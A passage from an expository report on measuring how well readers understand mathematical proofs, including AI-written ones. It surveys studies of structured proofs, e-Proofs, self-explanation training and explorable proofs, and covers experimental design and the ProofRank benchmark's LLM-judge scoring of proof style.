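Suppose judges prefer proof A to proof B three times out of four, and B to C two times out of three. The odds are 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, so exp(β) must be three times as large for A as for B, and twice as large for B as for C. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so we can set β to 0 for C. Then exp(β) is 1 for C, 2 for B and 6 for A, and β is about 0.69 for B and 1.79 for A. The formula predicts that judges will prefer A to C 6 times out of 7, or about 86% of the time. If they actually choose A only half the time, no single scale fits their decisions, perhaps because they compare A and C on different grounds.

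In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía-Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) applied the method to nine arguments that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. Sixteen mathematicians in Auckland and 22 at Rutgers University each made 20 comparisons, 760 in all. The instructions were to choose the argument that best explains why the result holds, and to ignore how any particular audience might receive it.

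| Argument | Score (β) |
|---|---|
| Elementary: factorises the equation in a few lines of prose | 1.52 |
| One line: states the factorisation | 1.23 |
| Substitution: replaces x with y + 1 | 1.01 |
| Contradiction: supposes there is a third solution | 0.78 |
| Contrapositive: supposes x is neither 1 nor 4 | 0.56 |
| Two columns: the elementary argument in more detail | −0.18 |
| Taylor series | −0.25 |
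| Visual: reshapes a cube | −1.97 |
| Experimental: finds the solutions numerically | −2.70 |

To measure agreement, the researchers repeatedly split the judges into two random halves, calculated scores from each half and correlated the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the halves agreed perfectly, and 0 would mean that their scores were unrelated. The average correlation was 0.882 in Auckland, 0.910 for groups of the same size at Rutgers and 0.947 for all the judges together.

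The elementary and two-column arguments use the same algebra, so they should explain equally well on an account like Steiner's, which is based only on the mathematics. But according to the formula, judges would prefer the elementary one about 85% of the time. Mejía-Ramos, Evans and colleagues suspect that the extra detail in the two-column argument hinders readers who don't need it. If so, the judges were thinking about readers despite their instructions, which fits the view that explanation is an effect on the reader. The visual argument's low score and the proof by contradiction's fairly high score go against common claims about which kinds of proof explain, but one example of each kind isn't enough to refute those claims.

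High agreement among the judges doesn't show what quality they were judging. The one-line argument came second although it contains little more than the factorisation. Perhaps some judges chose the argument they found neatest or quickest to read.

### Do mathematicians agree about proofs?

Inglis and Aberdein had found much less agreement. They showed one proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem to 112 mathematicians, including 47 PhD students. The theorem is that if finitely many points in the plane don't all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof comes from *Proofs from the Book*, a collection of especially beautiful arguments whose editors called this one "simply the best". Participants rated how accurately each of 20 adjectives described the proof, and the researchers combined the ratings into scores for aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility.

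On every dimension, some participants rated the proof high and others low. For aesthetics, about 60% rated it below the midpoint and 32% above. The participants fell roughly into three groups. The largest, with 51 people, found the proof beautiful, precise, useful and simple. Another 25 found it useful and simple but neither beautiful nor precise, and the remaining 36 gave it low scores on everything. Neither field nor career stage predicted how participants rated the proof.

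The 20 adjectives did not include "explanatory". In earlier work, mathematicians tended to call a proof explanatory if they also called it useful, precise and not intricate, so Inglis and Aberdein inferred that opinions about explanation would vary too. That inference is weak because the correlations were only moderate. Mejía-Ramos, Evans and colleagues therefore attribute the conflict mainly to method and think direct comparisons are better suited to assessing a single quality.

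Method probably explains much of it. Two mathematicians who rank proofs identically can still use a five-point scale differently, one saving "very accurate" for rare cases and the other using it freely. But the agreement in the 2021 study also looks stronger than it is, because its coefficients compare group averages, which can match closely even when individuals differ. The formula implies that a judge would prefer the one-line argument to the top-ranked one 43% of the time. The set also included a picture and a numerical experiment, which may not count as proofs, and their very low scores raise the correlation.

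Several competent write-ups of the same research proof would differ much less, so judges would probably agree less about them. Mejía-Ramos, Evans and colleagues say that if explanation depends on the reader, judges should agree less about complex or specialised proofs. A developer comparing AI write-ups this way will need many judges, and should check how much they agree before trusting the ranking.

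### Judging what readers write

Judges can measure how well readers understand a proof by comparing summaries the readers write, whereas ranking proofs measures what experts think of the proofs. In the task Davies developed, students summarise a proof that they can still see, and experts compare the summaries in pairs. This method is attractive for AI proofs because it doesn't require a separate test for every theorem.

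Kambhamettu and colleagues used a version of the task in which students described the proof from memory. An instructor who didn't know which tool each student had used compared the descriptions. In one pair, the instructor preferred a description full of algebra to one that explained the strategy in words, saying that precise answers need notation. The verbal description had the strategy right, so the comparison partly measured how formally the students wrote. Researchers who want to measure understanding should probably tell judges how much style counts.

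In the same study, a graduate student graded the descriptions, and a second grader independently marked some of them. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.82 for the level of detail, but only 0.56 for mathematical understanding and 0.44 for clarity, the two qualities that matter most here.

Different tests in one study can also give different results. Students who had used the explorable proofs did better on the comprehension questions but no better at putting the scrambled steps of a proof back in order. They placed 93% of pairs of steps in the right relative order, and the students who had used the chatbot placed 95%. With scores this high, there was little room for either tool to help.

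### What readers say about their own understanding

The easiest test is to ask readers whether they understood the proof, but Inglis and Mejía-Ramos warn that people often think they have when they haven't. One reason to take this warning seriously is e-Proofs, a reading aid whose annotated videos showed how the lines of a proof depend on one another. Students liked the videos, but according to Kambhamettu and colleagues, studies measured no improvement in comprehension.

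Self-report did better in their own experiment, where it favored the same format as the test scores. Students felt more successful with the explorable proofs than with the chatbot (6.1 against 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7), and they also answered the later questions better (an average of 2.59 out of 3 against 1.67). But the difference in ratings was about 13% of the scale, while the difference in scores was about 31%, so someone who had only the ratings would have concluded that the chatbot users understood nearly as much.

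Readers are a better source on narrower questions, such as which line they got stuck on or which step they had to reread. A writer can act on those answers directly. Testers should collect them before showing readers their scores, because seeing the scores would affect how they remember the reading.

### Designing an experiment on AI proofs

To test a company's claim that its model can rewrite difficult proofs so that people understand them, researchers would need to compare at least three versions of each proof: the AI system's original, the model's rewrite and a human expert's rewrite. Experts should confirm that each version is correct, and all three should use the same argument. When Alon and colleagues rewrote the unit distance proof, they simplified the mathematics as well as the prose, so a comparison with the original couldn't separate the two effects.

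Nobody can read the same theorem twice as a newcomer. Each reader should therefore see each theorem in only one version, with the versions rotated between groups:

| | Theorem 1 | Theorem 2 | Theorem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Original | AI rewrite | Expert rewrite |
| Group B | AI rewrite | Expert rewrite | Original |
| Group C | Expert rewrite | Original | AI rewrite |

Every reader then tries every kind of presentation, so a hard theorem can't lower the scores of only one kind. More than three theorems would be better, because a model may happen to explain three proofs well. The researchers should first test what the readers already know of the field, sort them into sets of similar ability and randomly divide each set among the groups. They should also exclude anyone who has seen the theorems before.

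Neither the readers nor the people marking their answers should know who or what wrote each version. Removing names isn't enough. In Gowers's test of 2013, voters noticed that every proof by his program ended with "we are done". The researchers should give all versions the same layout, remove stock phrases where they can, and ask readers at the end to guess the source. If the guesses are much better than chance, an apparent advantage for one version may partly reflect what readers think of AI.

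Researchers should publish their questions, marking scheme and main outcome before collecting data. A study with ten independent outcomes has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5% level even if the versions are equally good. If the claim is about understanding, the main outcome could be the score on comprehension questions, including some on where the ideas came from. Transfer and a test two weeks later could be further outcomes. The questions should be based on the argument, so that no version's wording gives its readers an advantage. If the claim is about checking, a separate group of readers should judge correct and faulty copies, with the same mistakes planted in every version.

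The researchers also need to decide in advance how long people can spend reading. A motivated proof is usually longer, so a short limit favours the terse version, while unlimited time may let determined readers work out whatever a bad version omits. The researchers could set a generous limit and record how long people take.

The main obstacle is finding enough readers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two separate groups, a study needs roughly 64 people in each. The rotation reduces this number because it compares each reader's results across versions. A university could find enough students for undergraduate or contest proofs, but some research fields have fewer than 64 specialists worldwide, and many of them will have heard about a famous result before an experiment begins. For proofs in those fields, the best available test may be to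 have a dozen experts each read one version and then try to explain the argument to a colleague.

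## Do explanations and reading aids improve understanding?

Most experiments on ways of presenting proofs have tested undergraduates with short proofs written by people. Students often liked the new formats but didn't score higher, which suggests that better presentation may not be enough. A short lesson in how to read proofs did raise their scores. Fewer experiments have studied AI-generated explanations, and several of those test whether people can check an answer rather than what they learn from it.

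### Structured proofs

Uri Leron proposed in 1983 writing proofs in levels. The top level gives the main ideas, and lower levels fill in the details. Between levels, the author may add a passage explaining why the proof continues as it does.

One of his examples is the theorem that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4. In the ordinary proof, we suppose that there are only finitely many, list them as p₁ = 3, p₂, ..., pₙ, and set M = 4p₂...pₙ + 3. No prime on the list divides M, and neither does 2, so every prime factor of M leaves remainder 1. A product of such numbers also leaves remainder 1, but M leaves remainder 3, which is a contradiction. The reader never learns why M has this form, or why 3 is missing from the product.

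Leron's version begins by stating that M must not be divisible by any prime on the list, but must have a prime factor that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. A passage between levels then looks for such a number. The natural first try is 4p₁...pₙ + 1, but this leaves remainder 1, so it may have no prime factor of the right kind. Adding 3 instead of 1 fixes that, but then M is divisible by 3, which is on the list, so 3 has to be left out of the product. This is a motivated proof in Morris's sense, because it explains what M is for and gives a plausible account of how someone could have found it.

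*Comprehending Structured Proofs* (Fuller, Weber and colleagues, 2014) tested the format online on 300 students from 50 highly ranked American mathematics departments. The proof about primes went to 98 students, and the other 202 read a calculus proof that x³ + 5x = 3x² + sin x has no solution except 0. The researchers randomly gave a third of the students the ordinary version, a third the structured version, and a third the structured version with a description of the format. The students then answered questions without looking back at the proof.

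| Correct answers | Calculus, ordinary | Calculus, structured | Primes, ordinary | Primes, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better summary | 63% | 76% | 67% | 74% |
| Transferring the method | 61% | 53% | 45% | 38% |
| Justifying a step | 85% | 84% | 54% | 40% |
| Applying the proof to a diagram or example | 69% | 78% | 91% | 63% |

Only two of these differences were statistically significant. Readers of the structured version were better at choosing a summary of the calculus proof and worse at applying the primes proof to an example.

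The wording of the example question may explain part of the second difference. In the question, 3, 7, 11 and 19 are assumed to be the only primes of the right kind, so M is 5,855. One answer follows the ordinary proof to its contradiction. Another factorises M as 5 × 1,171, where 1,171 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. If the researchers marked only the first answer as correct, as their discussion suggests, they marked down students who had found exactly the factor described at the start of the structured version.

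The most interesting question for motivated proofs is the transfer question about primes, which asks how to define M for primes that leave remainder 5 on division by 6. The answer is 6p₂...pₙ + 5, with the 5 left out of the product, so a student who had understood the search for the original M should have had an advantage. Readers of the structured version did slightly worse, but there were so few readers that a rough calculation gives a range from 28 percentage points worse to 14 points better. The structured version also changed the order of the argument, so even a clear result would not have shown the effect of the motivation alone.

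In separate interviews, five of six students complained that structured proofs jumped around. They had to keep the top level in mind while looking for the details further down. Some students liked that the passage on M showed the reasoning behind it, but one could not see why the first try was natural. Another, in a pilot study, said that such passages make the argument "sound like a story, not a proof". Fuller and colleagues suggest that a summary helps readers who already know the methods it mentions and may confuse those who don't. If so, an AI-written overview could help a specialist but be useless to a student.

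### e-Proofs

Lara Alcock of Loughborough University designed e-Proofs to preserve the explanations that lecturers give aloud and students forget. An e-Proof shows the whole proof on a series of screens. Each screen highlights part of it with boxes and arrows and has a short recorded commentary that students can replay.

Students liked the e-Proofs that Alcock had designed. In a survey of 38 students on her analysis course, the average score for their attitude to e-Proofs was 25.5 out of 32. *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs* (Roy, Inglis and Alcock, 2017) then tested how much students learned, and the result was unfavourable to e-Proofs.

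In a randomised experiment, 49 students studied a proof of Cauchy's generalised mean value theorem for 15 minutes, 21 with an e-Proof and 28 on paper. Both groups took a comprehension test, marked out of 18, immediately afterwards and again two weeks later. The average score fell by 2.8 points in the e-Proof group and 1.3 in the paper group, a statistically significant difference.

The groups' averages over the two tests were almost identical, so the e-Proof group must have scored about three-quarters of a point higher on the immediate test and about as much lower on the later one. This loss is modest and comes from one e-Proof in one course, but a researcher who had given only the immediate test would have concluded that e-Proofs were harmless and popular. A third group, which heard the same proof in a lecture, did significantly better than the e-Proof group on both tests, according to Fuller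 and colleagues.

Roy and colleagues then tracked the eye movements of 34 students as they read two ordinary proofs on paper-style screens and two e-Proofs. People's eyes rest longer on each spot when reading is more demanding. Each rest lasted about 301 milliseconds on average for ordinary proofs and 300 for e-Proofs with the commentary playing, but 287 for e-Proofs with the commentary off. The students seem to have put less effort into reading by themselves when they could also turn to a commentary.

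### Generic proofs

A generic proof shows that a general claim is true by working through one example, chosen so that the same steps work in every other case. To show that three consecutive whole numbers always add up to a multiple of 3, we can use 7 + 8 + 9. Moving 1 from the 9 to the 7 gives 8 + 8 + 8, which is 3 × 8. The same step works for any three consecutive whole numbers.

Tim Rowland, who promoted generic proofs for teaching number theory, reported that his students generally preferred them. But he found that some trainee teachers did not see the general argument in the example, while others generalised from examples too readily.

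There is little evidence on whether generic proofs improve comprehension. Malek and Movshovitz-Hadar gave students either a generic or an ordinary proof and then tested them. For proofs that used unfamiliar methods, students who read the generic version did better, but only three or four students read it. In 2020, Lew, Weber and Mejía Ramos noted in *Do Generic Proofs Improve Proof Comprehension?* that there were still few empirical studies.

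### Training the reader

Another approach is to change how people read a proof rather than the proof itself. Self-explanation training teaches students to stop at each line, identify its main idea, and explain it using earlier lines or what they already know. In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014) tested short training materials with one worked example and one practice proof. Students completed the training in 15 to 20 minutes and received no feedback.

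In their first experiment, 76 mathematics students at Loughborough studied either the training materials or a passage on the history of right-angled triangles. All then read the ordinary version of the proof about primes that leave remainder 3. On a comprehension test, the trained students averaged 18.2 out of 28 and the others averaged 14.2. The effect size, which is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of scores, was 0.95. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student did better than about 83% of the untrained ones.

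All the students were recorded commenting aloud on each line, and their comments may explain this result. Trained students averaged 11.5 real explanations, such as naming the definition that justified a step, compared with 5.8 for the others. The trained students were also less likely to say only that a line made sense.

The next experiment tracked the eye movements of 28 students. Training raised the average comprehension score to 7.6 out of 10, compared with 5.6 without it. Trained students' eyes rested longer on each spot and moved between lines more often. Mathematicians differ from undergraduates in the same ways when they read proofs.

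Hodds and colleagues ran their last experiment in ordinary calculus lectures. Half of the first-year students received the training booklet and half received a booklet on time management, depending on whether their student number was odd or even. Among the 107 students who attended both sessions, the effect size was 0.41 on the day of the training. Twenty days later, on a different proof, it was still 0.35, which would put the average trained student ahead of about 64% of the untrained students. The effect was smaller than in the laboratory but impressive for a quarter of an hour's reading.

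### Why the aids students liked did not always help

Roy and colleagues think that an e-Proof does work that readers need to do themselves. To learn from a text, people have to pick out what matters, organise it, and connect it with what they already know. An e-Proof shows readers where to look, and its commentary may interrupt them as they organise the material. Students can follow each explanation and honestly report that it helped, but if they connect it with little else they know, they soon forget it. Self-explanation training teaches readers to do this work themselves. Hodds and colleagues cite a review that fits this account, in which Wittwer and Renkl combined the results of many studies and found that adding a teacher's explanations to worked examples had limited benefits.

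Students' opinions of a format are therefore a poor guide to what they learn from it. In Fuller and colleagues' experiment, students who had first read a description of structured proofs liked them more than students who had not. Of those who took a side, 33 were favourable and 21 were not, compared with 20 and 37 among students who had not read the description. But those who had read it did no better on the test. Students also rated their understanding of the proof about the same whether they read the ordinary or the structured version.

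The results for aids and training are hard to compare because none of these experiments tested one against the other, and their comparison groups and delayed tests differed. The comparison group for e-Proofs studied the same proof on paper for the same time, whereas the comparison groups for training read about triangles or time management. Almost any practice in reading proofs might have helped more than that reading. In the delayed tests, Roy and colleagues measured what students remembered of one proof, while Hodds and colleagues measured whether students could still read a new one well.

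Training also has a limit for AI proofs, because it works only when readers can supply the missing reasons once they look for them. Undergraduates could do this for the proof about primes, but one expert reviewer of OpenAI's August results could not check several passages in Chapter 8 because they left out too much. Research mathematicians already do much of what the training teaches, so a 15-minute booklet is unlikely to help them with such passages, and someone has to improve the text instead.

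### Trials of AI explanations

*Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (2024), by Collins, Jiang and colleagues, is one of the earlier studies of language models as mathematical assistants. People ranging from undergraduates to professors tried to prove undergraduate theorems with help from InstructGPT, ChatGPT or GPT-4, and rated the answers. Answers rated more correct were usually rated more helpful too, but not always. Those models are now far out of date, and a high rating for helpfulness does not show that the user understood the proof.

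Later trials have often asked people to judge a solution while it is on the screen, as Kirchner and colleagues asked their checkers to do. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) tested which format best helped people find errors in solutions to school arithmetic problems. Each of 125 undergraduates saw ten solutions, some with planted errors, either as ordinary text or in one of three interactive displays.

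In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), participants checked four AI-generated solutions to problems of the same kind and wrote feedback to correct any mistakes. Half of the comparison used ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and the other half used reasoning written with the user in mind. The researchers excluded 36 people who repeatedly copied text from the problems or solutions, because this suggested they might be using outside tools. Such tools are a growing problem for online studies of understanding, since a participant can paste a comprehension question into a chatbot and submit a good answer without reading the proof.

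An explanation can also persuade people that a wrong answer is right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compares five conditions on questions like those in a competitive science exam. Some participants saw only the model's answer. Others also saw its reasoning, a summary of the reasoning, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments on both sides. Presenting arguments on both sides is sensible for proofs too, because a reader who sees the best objection to a step has a reason to examine it.

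These designs suit questions about oversight. To find out what people have learned, researchers have to take the explanation away before asking.

### A proof that readers can run

Kambhamettu and colleagues did this in their 2026 study of explorable proofs, which let readers try a written proof on numbers they choose.

One of the theorems is that x² − 1 is not prime for any whole number x greater than 2. The proof sets n = x² − 1 and factorises it as r × s, where r = x − 1 and s = x + 1. Since x is greater than 2, both r and s are greater than 1, so n has a factor other than 1 and itself. A reader who moves a slider to x = 5 sees n = 24, r = 4 and s = 6 beside the relevant steps. At x = 2, r is 1 and n is 3, which is prime. The display then marks the step "r is greater than 1" as broken, which shows the reader why the proof needs x to be greater than 2. Clicking on r shows where the proof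 defines it and which later steps use it.

Kambhamettu and colleagues build each proof in four stages.

1. A coding agent, Claude Code, writes a Lean proof that should follow the prose. It has to prove the same facts in the same order, name each intermediate fact, and mark which written step each block of code belongs to.
2. A language model, GPT-5.1, links the written steps and symbols to the Lean code.
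3. The system compares what Lean knows before and after each step, and works out which earlier facts the step relies on.
4. It runs the Lean proof on the reader's number and puts the resulting values into short templates that GPT-5.1 has written.

Lean supplies the values, so the language model doesn't have to do the arithmetic, but the model can still attach a value to the wrong sentence. Kambhamettu and colleagues consider this the worst kind of error, because readers may trust it more knowing that the value came from Lean. The system also makes mistakes in linking steps, and in one proof from the study it recovered 19 of 22 links correctly.

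The system is meant for short undergraduate proofs that take numbers as inputs, consist mostly of algebra, and reason forwards from their assumptions. It can fail even on these. In one example, the written proof showed that n² − 1 is a multiple of 8 for every odd n by factorising n² − 1 as (n + 1)(n − 1), but the Lean proof replaced n with 2k + 1, so the system could not match the steps. Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof. A slider would also not help with many research theorems, because a statement about infinite groups or smooth flows has no obvious number to vary.

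### What sixteen students can show

The 16 students had 15 minutes with each tool, and the chatbot was Google's Gemini. After using explorable proofs, the students answered the comprehension questions better and wrote descriptions of the proofs that the instructor usually preferred, in 31 of 40 comparisons for one theorem and 36 of 40 for the other. TrueSkill, a program that rates players from their game results, turned these choices into a rating for each description. The effect sizes for the ratings were 2.14 and 3.47.

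Those numbers are much larger than the 0.95 for self-explanation training, but the two are not comparable, because those numbers describe ratings calculated from one person's choices rather than test marks. The instructor also wanted answers in mathematical notation, and the explorable proofs included worked algebra at every step, so the students who used them may have learned the expected style of answer as well as the proof.

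For each theorem, the study compares only two groups of eight descriptions. A comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the effect size is about 1.5 or more. Significant differences found in small studies therefore tend to be overestimates, because a smaller observed difference would not have been significant. The advantage on the comprehension questions is good evidence that explorable proofs helped these students, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much they would help others.

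The study cannot show which part of the system helped. Students tried an average of 10.8 examples with explorable proofs and asked the chatbot only 2.8 questions, and one never used the chatbot. Perhaps the main benefit was being able to try numbers quickly. For theorems this simple, a web page with a few formulas could calculate n, r and s without Lean. Kambhamettu and colleagues reply that the formal proof makes such quick exploration possible. That argument would be stronger for longer proofs, where writing the formulas by hand would be tedious.

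The study also had no group that read the proof without a tool, so the chatbot may have helped students less than explorable proofs did, or it may have distracted them from the proof and left them worse off than with no tool.

None of these experiments tested mathematicians on research-level AI proofs. None isolated the effect of motivation, though Fuller and colleagues' structured proof about primes comes closest. The evidence for explaining AI proofs to experts therefore still comes mainly from experts' comments on the ones they have read.

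### Can a proof be too easy to read?

The e-Proof results suggest that an AI system that explains every step of a proof may leave people with less understanding, if they understand a proof by working on it. Psychologists call obstacles that slow learners down but help them remember "desirable difficulties". On this view, a mathematician who spends a week reconstructing a terse argument may gain more than one who reads a perfect explanation in an hour.

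Kambhamettu and colleagues reply that some of the work of reading a proof is essential to understanding it, such as working out why a step is true or necessary. They consider other work incidental, such as substituting numbers, keeping track of variables and remembering where a symbol came from, and say a computer can take it over. In their study, students felt less rushed with explorable proofs but did not find the task significantly less mentally demanding. The researchers take this as a sign that the essential work remained. This is weak evidence, because the average rating for mental demand was lower with explorable proofs (3.1 against 3.6 out of 7), and 16 students are too few to rule out a difference.

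Effort does not automatically produce understanding. In *Does generating examples aid proof production?*, Iannone, Inglis and colleagues (2011) asked undergraduates to study a new concept either by making up their own examples or by reading worked solutions to the same tasks. Those who made up examples were no better at writing proofs afterwards. Similarly, someone who spends a day discovering that an estimate in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code plays no part in the main theorem learns little about fluids.

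Kambhamettu and colleagues accept that what counts as incidental depends on the reader. Substituting numbers by hand may be useful practice for a student still learning algebra, but it wastes an expert's time. Similarly, a good student might learn more by searching for Leron's M before reading the answer, but most students would probably give up.

A better aid might therefore give readers something to do. Roy and colleagues suggest e-Proofs that require a response from the student. An AI system could ask readers to justify the steps they can manage and could explain the others in full, but it would first have to find out what each reader knows. Explorable proofs already involve readers to some extent by letting them choose which numbers to try. In the recorded sessions, many readers began with values that broke the theorem's assumptions, which is one way to find out what the assumptions do.

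An easy explanation is less of a risk for people who only need to check a solution, since they don't have to remember it, but it could make a mistake easier to miss. For people who want to learn the mathematics, the next experiment should compare explorable proofs with the plain text and test everyone again two weeks later, because Roy and colleagues' e-Proof also looked harmless at first and its harm showed only on the second test.

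## Can readability be scored without human readers?

Experiments with readers are slow, and developers need far more judgements than people can supply. Ranking 13 models on 382 problems by comparing their solutions in pairs could take 29,796 comparisons for each quality being judged, or about 2,500 hours of reading at five minutes per comparison. Training needs even more judgements. Eight attempts at each of the 17,503 contest problems that Shao and colleagues used would give about 140,000 proofs to score. Developers therefore want a program to do the scoring, either by measuring something in the text or by using an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares texts in place of a person.

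A readability score made without human readers is a proxy for how well people understand a proof. Several good proxies appeared in 2026, but nobody has yet shown that they predict what readers understand.

### Five measures of a correct proof

In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) present ProofRank, a benchmark that compares the writing in models' correct proofs. They asked each model for complete solutions to 382 school-level competition problems with known answers. GPT-OSS-120B, a freely available OpenAI model, checked each final answer and then whether every step followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact.

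Petrov and colleagues compare two models on a problem only if both solved it, because wrong solutions often look elegant. When they dropped this rule, the ratings of the most accurate models mostly fell. Step-3.5-Flash, which solved only 34% of the problems, rose on all four measures they recalculated.

The measure of conciseness is how much of a solution is superfluous. A language model shortens the solution as far as it can without changing the logical argument, and the compressibility ratio is

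C = (words in the original)/(words in the shortened version).

Suppose one solution shrinks from 600 words to 500 and another from 300 to 150. Their ratios of original to shortened length are 1.2 and 2, so the first counts as more concise even though it is twice as long. Using the ratio allows for approaches that need more words. The solutions tie if their ratios differ by no more than 10% of the larger ratio.

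For the next two measures, GPT-OSS-120B compares two correct solutions to the same problem and picks the one that does better on the measure. Computational ease means avoiding brute-force algebra, long lists of cases and other heavy calculation. Cognitive simplicity means that the argument is easy to follow, which depends on how difficult its techniques are and how many of its connections aren't obvious.

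Diversity concerns a model's range. The model solves a problem four times, and GPT-OSS-120B groups the correct solutions by technique. If Pⱼ is the share that use technique j, the score is the entropy

H = −(P₁ log P₁ + P₂ log P₂ + ...).

If all four proofs use induction, H = 0. If two use induction, one uses geometry and one uses algebra, the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and H is about 1.04 with natural logarithms. H is highest, about 1.39, when all four use different techniques.

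Adaptivity measures whether a model can use a technique on request, as a student practising for an exam might want. The techniques come from human solutions, and an attempt succeeds only if it is correct and really uses the technique.

Adaptivity is the only measure on which Petrov and colleagues consider a higher score always better. An expert may want the most compressed argument while a beginner needs the steps spelled out, and a tedious calculation may leave fewer gaps than a clever idea. They therefore recommend using the other scores to choose a model for a particular purpose.

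### How the models compare

The comparisons give Bradley–Terry ratings, on a scale where a model rated 400 points above another should win about 73% of the time. These are the results for eight of the 13 models. Accuracy is the share of problems a model solved completely.

| Model | Accuracy | Conciseness | Computational ease | Cognitive simplicity | Diversity | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
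| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 1944 | 1609 | 1256 | 1135 | 1619 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 1295 | 1566 | 1338 | 1236 | 1484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 1973 | 1636 | 1306 | 1246 | 1431 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.2% | 463 | 852 | 1096 | 1227 | 1314 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 165 | 1027 | 1169 | 1287 | 1264 |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 850 | 829 | 1182 | 1132 | 1139 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.9% | 1144 | 988 | 1266 | 1311 | 1049 |
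| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3% | 1051 | 1414 | 1215 | 1175 | 1011 |

The models differ most in conciseness. Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions were on average 3.5 times as long as their shortened versions, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's were 1.4 times as long. The two Gemini models often restate the goal, define things at length and repeat the result at the end. These results suggest that the tendency of AI proofs to dwell on trivialities, which Tao complained about, varies a great deal between models.

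A model's accuracy is a poor guide to its style. Accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.89 with adaptivity, but adaptivity counts only correct solutions. Its correlations with the other measures are between 0.2 and 0.4, which are hard to distinguish from zero with only 13 models.

Cognitive simplicity comes closest to legibility, but the models' ratings on it differ little. According to the ratings, the judge would prefer the highest-rated of the 13 models to the lowest-rated only 65% of the time. Qwen3-8B, a small model that solved 8.1% of the problems, was rated 1324, close to the top. On the few problems it solved, the judge found its solutions about as easy to follow as GPT-5.4's.

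### What prompting can change

Petrov and colleagues also instructed 11 of the models to write in particular styles. For each instruction, the table shows the median change in the rating it targets and its effect on accuracy in percentage points.

| Instruction | Change in rating | Median change in accuracy | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to follow | +66 | −1.8 | 14.7 |
| Harder to follow | −262 | −1.1 | 11.8 |
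| Less calculation | +250 | −2.3 | 13.4 |
| More calculation | −181 | +0.5 | 13.4 |
| Brief, mild wording | +634 | −5.5 | 15.6 |
| Brief, strong wording | +1114 | −10.9 | 31.7 |

Brevity was the easiest quality to improve, but improving it lowered scores the most. When asked to be brief, models skipped important steps or asserted them without proof, so their solutions failed the completeness check. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 93% to about 62%. The mild wording of the request produced more than half of the improvement in brevity with half the drop in score.

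Asking the models for proofs that are easier to follow had little effect. A gain of 66 points means that the judge would pick the new version only about 54% of the time. Either the models already write about as simply as they can, or the judge can't detect the improvement. The models were much better at making their proofs harder to follow.

Asking for several methods in one answer raised the average number of distinct methods per problem from 1.78 to 2.39 and lowered accuracy by a median of 11 points. The models ranked in mostly the same order with the instructions as without them. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro was still the wordiest when every model was told to be brief.

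### Does the judge agree with people?

To check the scores, three of the researchers compared pairs of solutions. An outsider with experience of the International Mathematical Olympiad compared some of the same pairs. Two people's judgments counted as 100% agreement if they matched, 50% if only one was a tie, and 0% if they favored opposite solutions.

On cognitive simplicity, people agreed with one another 80.7% of the time, and the judge agreed with the researchers 85.3% of the time. For computational ease, the figures were 84.8% and 82.1%. The judge therefore does about as well as another person would on these two qualities. When it scored each solution from 0 to 10 instead of comparing solutions, agreement fell to about 66%, which is a good reason to use comparisons.

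Annotators agreed on which solution was more concise only 58.2% of the time, not much more than the roughly 50% expected by chance. The solutions were wordy in different ways, and different annotators noticed different kinds of wordiness. The compressibility ratio matched their choices 59.9% of the time, while choosing the shorter text matched only 42.3%. The ratio is clearly better than counting words, but the annotators agreed too little with each other for it to match them closely.

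People agreed much more often, 85.1% of the time, about which solution was more insightful, meaning that it introduced ideas a reader could use elsewhere. ProofRank doesn't score insight, although insight is closer to what mathematicians say is missing from AI proofs.

One of the problems asks how many rooks we can place on a 2025 × 2025 board if no rook may attack four others. Each rook must then have a clear path to the border in at least one direction. If a rook is not on the border, its path ends at an empty border square, and no two rooks' paths can end at the same one. So there are at most as many rooks as border squares, which is 8,096, and filling the border achieves this. Two annotators compared a solution based on this idea with a shorter one that counted sets of rooks. Both found the border solution wordier but more elegant and more insightful, so a reward for conciseness alone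 would have favoured the other one.

In this check, the outsider compared only 22 pairs for each quality, and the other annotators had worked on the benchmark together. All the annotators judged the solutions but were not tested on them afterwards. The results therefore show that the judge can predict the opinions of a few people who are good at competition mathematics, but not that it can predict whether a student will understand a solution.

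### Biases of LLM judges

Studies cited by Petrov and colleagues found that LLM judges tend to rate an answer higher if it comes first, is longer, or is their own.

The preference for whichever answer comes first is the easiest to correct. Petrov and colleagues randomise the order and add a number γ to the usual formula, so that the probability that proof a beats proof b when a comes first is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(βₐ − β_b + γ))).

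If γ were 0.4, the first of two equally good proofs would win about 60% of the time. Estimating γ from the data keeps this advantage out of the ratings.

A preference for long answers is harder to correct, because a longer proof may be easier to follow. A judge that prefers Pólya's search to the short proof of Carleman's inequality may be responding to the motivation or only to the length. One could test this by padding the short proof with empty commentary until it is as long as Pólya's search, then checking whether its score rises too.

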